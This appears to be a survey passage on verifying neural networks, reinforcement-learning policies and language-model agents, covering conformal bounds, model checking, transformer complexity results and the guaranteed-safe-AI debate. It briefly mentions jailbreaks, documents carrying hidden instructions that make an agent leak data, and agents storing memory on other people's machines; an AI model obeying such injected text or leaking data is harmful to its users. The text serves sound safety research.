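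Sampling cannot overcome undecidability for POMDPs. If a randomised algorithm had a 99% chance of answering correctly for every POMDP, a deterministic program could work through its possible random choices and return the most likely answer. The undecidability theorem rules out such a program.

### Conformal guarantees for large networks

Sampling can also replace the worst-case analysis of a network over a region of inputs. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, use conformal inference, which turns a sample into a prediction interval:

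1. Draw m random inputs from the region. Give each a score, such as the distance between its output and the output for the original image.
2. Sort the scores and take the second largest as the threshold.
3. Predict that a new random input from the same distribution will stay within the threshold.

If more than a fraction ε of all inputs lies above the threshold, then at most one of the m samples fell among the highest-scoring fraction ε. The probability of this is

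(1 − ε)^m + m · ε · (1 − ε)^(m−1).

For ε = 0.001 and m = 8,000, the threshold covers at least 99.9% of inputs with 99.7% confidence. Hashemi and colleagues apply this method to networks with 5 to 66 million weights that label every pixel of an image. Coverage for the largest network is 99%. Average running times ranged from 3.5 to 18 minutes.

The verifier NNV has a similar mode. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) test it in *NNV3* on TinyYOLO, an object-detection network. They train a simpler network to imitate TinyYOLO, compute the simpler network's possible outputs, and enlarge this set by a conformal bound on the difference between the two networks. With 9,230 samples, the result has 99.9% coverage at 99.9% confidence. They tried three of the benchmark's 72 properties, and all three passed, taking 111 to 132 seconds each.

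Tumlin and colleagues point out that the computed set may omit some outputs. Those outputs can lie far outside the set. For example, if a network adds up 3,072 inputs, each between −1 and 1, its highest possible output is 3,072. But if the inputs are independent and uniformly random, the standard deviation of the sum is only 32, so 99.9% of outputs are below 99. A conformal bound near 100 would be valid for random noise but useless against an attacker, who can set every input to 1.

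### Guarantees for reinforcement learning policies

For policies, random runs are often exactly what a guarantee should cover. Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, consider a simulated robot that must reach a goal in time without entering a hazard. Their method requires the ability to run the policy in the environment, but no model of how the environment works. From about 10,000 runs, they conclude with 99.99999% confidence that the policy fails with probability at most 0.009. If no runs had failed, the bound would have been 0.0016, so some must have failed.

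The paper also uses the old policy's bound to derive one for a modified policy before anyone has run it. If no action becomes more than α times as likely as before, the failure probability over T steps is at most α^T times the old bound. With T = 21, this new bound reaches 1 at α = 1.25, so it gives no information. Bounds from 1,000 runs of the modified policies stayed at about 0.025 over the same range. Testing the new policy is therefore far more informative, but it is only acceptable if a failure during the test does no harm.

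*Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks its certified bounds against 10 million runs per environment. All the bounds were correct, and the tightest were for very safe policies. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification* (2026) tests controllers for a cart-pole and a quadrotor with ε and δ both at 1%. Policies trained with standard deep reinforcement learning failed the test even though their training had converged, while policies trained with a method that gradually widens the range of operating conditions passed.

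The guarantee becomes weaker when the runs come from a learned model. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains a backup policy that takes over when an action looks too risky. It can give statistical safety guarantees when it learns the transition probabilities of a small environment from data. The guarantee for the deep-learning version assumes that the learned model is correctly calibrated, which the method does not establish.

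### Does it count as verification?

Researchers disagree about whether to call sampling-based results "formal verification". *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification* calls its test "formal verification", and *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses the term in its title. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* separates formal from probabilistic methods and argues that empirical testing alone cannot rule out rare failures. Tumlin and colleagues place probabilistic verification between exact methods and testing.

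The probability δ that a statistical result is wrong is a weak objection to sampling, because a relatively small number of extra runs makes δ much smaller. Reducing δ from one in a thousand to one in a billion raises the number of runs only from 38,000 to 107,000. Conventional verifiers also make mistakes, as the false proofs at VNN-COMP show.

A more serious objection is that the guarantee permits a small fraction of failures and covers only one distribution. Only a worst-case proof can establish that no input in a region causes a collision, or that no attacker can succeed. But in a random environment, the requirement is often itself a probability, which a sound statistical bound verifies directly.

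In the platelet study, about 38,000 simulated runs would estimate the trained policy's 2.9% probability of running out of stock to within one percentage point. The optimal policy's exact probability is about 3 × 10^−10, and confirming a bound that low with 95% confidence would take about ten billion runs without a failure.

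## What stands in the way for agents built on language models?

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program turns the model into an agent by describing the situation in text, letting the model write until it names an action, carrying out the action and appending the result to the text. Sampling works for such an agent as it does for any other policy, provided somebody can simulate the situations the agent will meet, but exact methods are much harder to apply.

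### How the sizes compare

Meta published the weights of its language model Llama 3.1 in 2024. The table compares the largest version with three networks from the 2025 competition that Kaulen and colleagues describe.

| Network | Weights | Input | What a verifier can cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu: collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 numbers | large parts of the input space |
| ViT: small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 colour values | changes of 1/255 per value, for 63% of queries |
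| VGGNet16: photographs | 138 million | 150,000 colour values | small changes, sometimes to a single pixel |
| Llama 3.1 | 405 billion | up to 131,072 tokens | no comparable result |

Llama 3.1 has almost 3,000 times as many weights as VGGNet16 and more than five million times as many as the ViT networks, which share its basic architecture. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, from 2025, has about a trillion weights.

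The number of possible inputs is also enormous. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so there are 128,256^n possible texts of n tokens. That is about 2 × 10^15 texts of three tokens, 10^51 of ten tokens, and 10^669,500 that fill the context window, the longest text the model can read at once.

But this number alone does not prevent verification. VGGNet16 has roughly 10^360,000 possible inputs if each colour value has 256 levels, and a verifier can cover a huge number of them in one calculation because similar images form a box. Texts do not form useful boxes, since the same words can have opposite meanings in a different order, as in "Delete the copies, not the originals" and "Delete the originals, not the copies". A verifier can draw a box around the lists of numbers that represent the tokens inside the network, but most points in this box correspond to no text, and a paraphrase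 may lie far outside it.

### Bounding attention

Language models use the transformer architecture, whose central operation is attention. For each token, the network computes a score s_j for every token j that it may take into account. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1,

a_j = e^(s_j) / (e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_K)),

and the network uses them to average information from the K tokens. Every weight depends on every score, and each score is a product of two quantities that both depend on the input. The network is therefore no longer piecewise linear, and fixing which units are active does not turn the query into a linear program.

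Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, solve one part of this problem exactly. Given the lowest and highest possible value of each score, they show how to find the smallest possible weighted average of numbers c_j. They prove that the minimum occurs when the tokens with the smallest c_j have their highest scores and all others have their lowest. Only the dividing point between the two groups is unknown, so for K tokens it is enough to check K + 1 candidates.

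Take three tokens with c = 0, 1 and 5, and let every e^(s_j) lie between 1 and 3. The four candidates are

- all low: (0 + 1 + 5)/3 = 2
- first high: (0 + 1 + 5)/5 = 1.2
- first two high: (0 + 3 + 5)/7 ≈ 1.14
- all high: (0 + 3 + 15)/9 = 2

so the minimum is 8/7. For 49 tokens, there are 50 candidates instead of 2^49 combinations of high and low scores.

The method greatly improved the results for small transformers that classify handwritten digits. Here the tokens are patches of the image, and each percentage is the share of correctly classified images for which the verifier proved that no permitted change alters the answer.

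| Task | Tokens | Largest change per pixel | Standard bounds | Exact softmax step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 16 | 0.02 | 74% | 92% |
| 0 or 1 | 16 | 0.03 | 20% | 78% |
| 0 or 1 | 16 | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26% |
| 0 or 1 | 49 | 0.03 | 47% | 93% |
| All ten digits | 16 | 0.02 | 3% | 13% |
| All ten digits | 16 | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1% |

The final result is still only a bound, because the method treats the scores as independent although a real input changes them together. On artificial test problems, the share of cases it could prove fell from 18% with four tokens to 0.7% with 16, and to zero with 32 or more. The 49-token digit classifier was easier to verify than the 16-token one, so length is not the only factor. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi think exact methods cannot scale to this kind of attention.

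### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

Understanding how a network reaches its answers can shorten a proof about its performance. Jason Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers to name the largest of several numbers and tried 102 ways of proving a lower bound on the models' accuracy.

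The simplest proof runs the network on every input. With four numbers from 0 to 63, that means 64^4, or about 17 million, runs. A shorter proof uses the network's mechanism. If the network attends more to larger numbers and copies the one it attends to most, the proof only has to bound how far the weights deviate from this description. Shorter proofs tended to give weaker bounds, but for the same length, a more faithful explanation gave a stronger bound. The main difficulty was that small deviations with no recognisable pattern add up.

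These guarantees cover average accuracy over a known set of inputs, so they permit errors on individual inputs. They also concern a task whose correct answer has a one-line definition. Nobody has a comparably complete explanation of a language model, or a definition of the correct answer to an arbitrary prompt.

### How hard transformers are to verify

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) ask in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* whether any input makes a given transformer encoder output 1. This is a safety question if an output of 1 marks a violation. The encoders they study read a complete text and return one value, as a spam filter might.

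| Assumptions | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Texts of any length, exact numbers | Undecidable |
| Texts of any length, number of bits grows with the logarithm of the length | Undecidable |
| At most n tokens, n written in unary | NP-complete |
| At most n tokens, n written in binary | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Texts of any length, fixed number of bits, position signals that repeat | In NEXPTIME |
| Texts of any length, fixed number of bits, any position signals | Decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |

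The undecidability proof uses a puzzle in which tiles form a staircase, with one tile in the first row, two in the second and so on. The first and last tiles are given, and only certain tiles may be neighbours. No algorithm can decide whether such a staircase exists, because its rows can record the successive memory contents of a computer.

A text lists the tiles row by row, and the transformer checks the rules. If rows are counted from 0, a tile in row i comes i + 1 places before its neighbour in the next row. For example, the third tile in the text is in row 1, so its neighbour is the fifth tile. Attention can look up this neighbour if the network represents every position exactly.

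This check fails for very long texts because a fixed number of bits can distinguish only finitely many positions. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) proves that softmax attention can also give nonzero weight to only a bounded number of tokens. In the standard 16-bit format, the smallest positive number is 2^−24, so weights that add up to 1 can be nonzero for at most about 17 million tokens. Sälzer and colleagues show that when the position signals repeat, any network that accepts some text also accepts one of at most exponential length, so a program can in principle find such a text.

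*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) shows that the problem has even higher complexity when each token attends to exactly one other token. It is then complete for EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with exponential memory. The shortest text that such a network accepts can be doubly exponentially long, because a small transformer can check that a text counts correctly up to 2^(2^N), where N is proportional to the transformer's size.

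No deployed model reads texts of that length. Deployed models have a fixed number of bits and a limited context window, so the row of the table with n in unary applies to them. In that row, a text that causes a violation is itself a short proof of the violation, since anyone can run the model on it. One example is a successful jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets around a model's safety training. Showing that no jailbreak exists is in coNP, like showing that a ReLU network is safe. This assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. If it chooses tokens at random, the question is about probabilities and can require counting.

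The hardness results have gaps. Sälzer and colleagues replace softmax with a function that considers only the highest scores, and they don't know whether their results hold for softmax. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026) leaves reasoning in intermediate steps, which language models commonly use, to future work. Bollig notes that the full transformer architecture can simulate any computer if it can write without limit, and that researchers don't yet know for which restricted versions interesting properties are decidable.

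### What changes when the agent can write files

An agent whose only memory is its context window is a finite-state controller, although one with up to 10^669,500 memory values. If it can save notes to a file, clear the window and read the notes later, the window no longer limits its memory.

In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2023), Dale Schuurmans connected an existing language model to an external memory and had it imitate a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols. Such a machine can run any program but has only about 30 rules, so the model has little to do and Schuurmans could check its response to each case. With unlimited storage, no algorithm can decide for every such agent and every starting file whether the agent will ever take a certain action.

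Real disks are finite, so the question is decidable again, but as with recurrent memory, it is no easier to answer in practice. An agent with internet access can also rent storage or leave text on other people's machines. A verifier would have to include all of this storage in the description of the environment.

### Checking an agent through a small model

A language model can be model-checked like any other policy if its environment is small enough. Gross and colleagues did this for five models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights. In the frozen lake environment, which has 16 cells, the agent has to reach a goal without falling into the water, but it slips sideways two thirds of the time.

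| Policy | Probability of falling in | Reachable states | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5 billion | 0.98 | 17 | 15,276 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.97 | 17 | 13 |
| Gemma 3n | 0.96 | 17 | 3 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 0.96 | 17 | 14 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.18 | 14 | 0 |

Mistral looks perfectly safe, but it never reaches the goal, which the safety property does not require. The only way to stay within four states without falling in is to choose "up" every time and slide along the top edge.

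DeepSeek-R1 took about 15 minutes per state, probably because it reasons at length before it answers. Llama took 678 seconds for a stock trading task with 691 states, or about one second per state. At that speed, a chain of 1.8 million states would take about three weeks to build.

The results are exact for one model, one wording of the prompt, one random seed and one program that reads the answers. They don't cover the agent's earlier conversation, because the policy has to be memoryless, or anything the hand-written environment omits.

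One can also analyse the text a model produces. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) treats text generation as a Markov chain. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes guaranteed bounds on the probability that the response to a given prompt has a certain property. It explores a tree of possible responses. If the responses explored so far have a total probability of 0.90 with the property and 0.04 without it, the true probability lies between 0.90 and 0.96, whatever the unexplored responses contain.

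In tests with five language models, BEAVER flagged as risky up to 7.6 times as many prompts as a sampling-based method did. It works best when the first few tokens determine the outcome. If every token of a 100-token response has probability 0.9, the complete response has a probability of only 0.00003, so BEAVER may have to explore a vast number of alternatives. A bound for one prompt also doesn't apply to other prompts, although Wadhwa and colleagues can extend their results statistically to a distribution of prompts.

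Agents with many tools need a coarser description. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), the states in such models record information such as task progress, memory, earlier tool calls and whether a user has logged in. Some systems allow the language model to choose any action at any time. This is the all-policies question, and it avoids analysing the network. If a bank's transfer tool works only after the user logs in, a model checker can prove that no transfer through this tool precedes a login, whichever language model the bank uses. The proof does not cover an agent that persuades a logged-in customer to send money to a fraudster.

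Other systems learn probabilities from the agent's past behaviour. *ProbGuard* (2025) describes each situation with yes/no predicates that experts choose for the application, and builds a Markov chain whose states are combinations of their values. If there are only a few predicates, a model checker can analyse the chain immediately. ProbGuard uses the chain to warn of danger while the agent is running.

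The weakness is that situations that match on every predicate may lead to different outcomes. Suppose one predicate records that the agent has opened an external document. In 99% of past cases the document was harmless, and in 1% it contained hidden instructions that made the agent leak data half the time. The learned chain gives a leak probability of 0.5% per document. This is right on average, but an attacker who writes the document succeeds 50% of the time. More data makes the average more precise without revealing this difference. Adding a predicate for hidden instructions would help only if a program can recognise them reliably.

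### What a faster verifier would not supply

If a program could instantly answer every question about a transformer, it could tell us whether any prompt makes the model output a particular password, because that question refers only to the model's input and output. But we would have to define helping somebody break into a computer in terms of tokens before the program could tell us whether an agent will ever do it. The same command may test a company's network for weaknesses or attack it, depending on who gave permission.

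Bollig describes the same problem for image classifiers. It is extremely difficult to specify precisely which images show a dog, and anyone who could do it would probably not need a neural network. He suggests properties that are easier to formalise, such as robustness to small changes, and lists finding useful specifications for transformers among the open questions. For agents, the formal properties in use mostly concern spending limits, permissions and the order of tool calls. An agent can satisfy all of these and still write a program with a hidden security flaw.

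Verification also needs a model of the environment, which is missing. The researchers in the bridge and platelet studies could list every possible event because they decided what could happen. An agent that sends emails, edits software and browses the web affects people and programs that no one has modelled. Delgrange observes that methods for verifying agents during training assume an accurate model of everything relevant to safety, require known dynamics, or fail to scale to large problems. He expects the first two assumptions not to hold in open environments, where guarantees are needed most.

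### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to avoid analysing the network. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose that powerful AI systems write programs along with proofs that the programs meet a specification. Finding a proof may be extremely hard, but a program that checks it needs only a few hundred lines of code. They also hope to extract what a network has learned into ordinary code and verify that code instead of the network.

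*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a general framework with three parts: a model of how the AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof or a bound on the probability of harm. Clark Barrett, who helped develop Reluplex, is a co-author of the paper.

This approach does get around the complexity theorems. No algorithm has to decide whether an arbitrary agent is safe, because an agent that cannot supply a proof is not allowed to act. For instance, a small program could let a car carry out a neural network's commands only while the distance to the next obstacle exceeds the stopping distance, which is 40 metres for the car described earlier. The proof needs only the braking formula, so it holds even if the network has a trillion weights.

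Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols and applies to the physical world only as far as the symbols model that world accurately. The threats people worry about most, such as engineered diseases, involve biology and human behaviour, for which no sufficiently accurate models exist. Even a good model would need precise data about the present state of the world, which nobody can collect. He also doubts that AI will provide such models soon enough to help.

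On ice, for example, the car's brakes may slow it by only 2 metres per second every second, so it needs 100 metres to stop. The car crashes even though the proof that it stops within 40 metres is still mathematically correct.

Proponents reply that a model can be cautious instead of accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for models that include uncertainty about their own correctness. Nora Ammann, a co-author, argued in a January 2025 reply to critics that useful guarantees do not require a complete model of the world. If the car always assumes ice, it keeps a distance of 100 metres and stays safe on dry roads too, although it drives more cautiously there than necessary.

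How well this reply works depends on the application. The worst case for braking is known, and a car can still drive when the verifier assumes it. For an agent that gives advice to millions of people, the only known worst case is that anything could happen, and a verifier that assumed this would have to forbid every answer. Dickson's objection is therefore strong for general-purpose assistants and much weaker for machines whose dangerous effects depend on a few measurable quantities.

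Delgrange (2026) proposes generating the missing models automatically. When an agent encounters something new, a language model writes a description of the environment in PRISM's modelling language and proposes a formal specification. Storm checks the description against the specification, and the language model uses any counterexamples to revise its work. If a corridor in the warehouse is blocked, for example, the system would generate a new description and plan a different route.

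This is a research agenda without experiments. Delgrange calls the loop challenging because the generated programs may be inconsistent. A model checker can detect some of these inconsistencies, but not that a description of a warehouse leaves out the forklifts, because a warehouse without forklifts is consistent. Only observations of the real warehouse can reveal the omission, and the agent may not observe a forklift until it collides with one.
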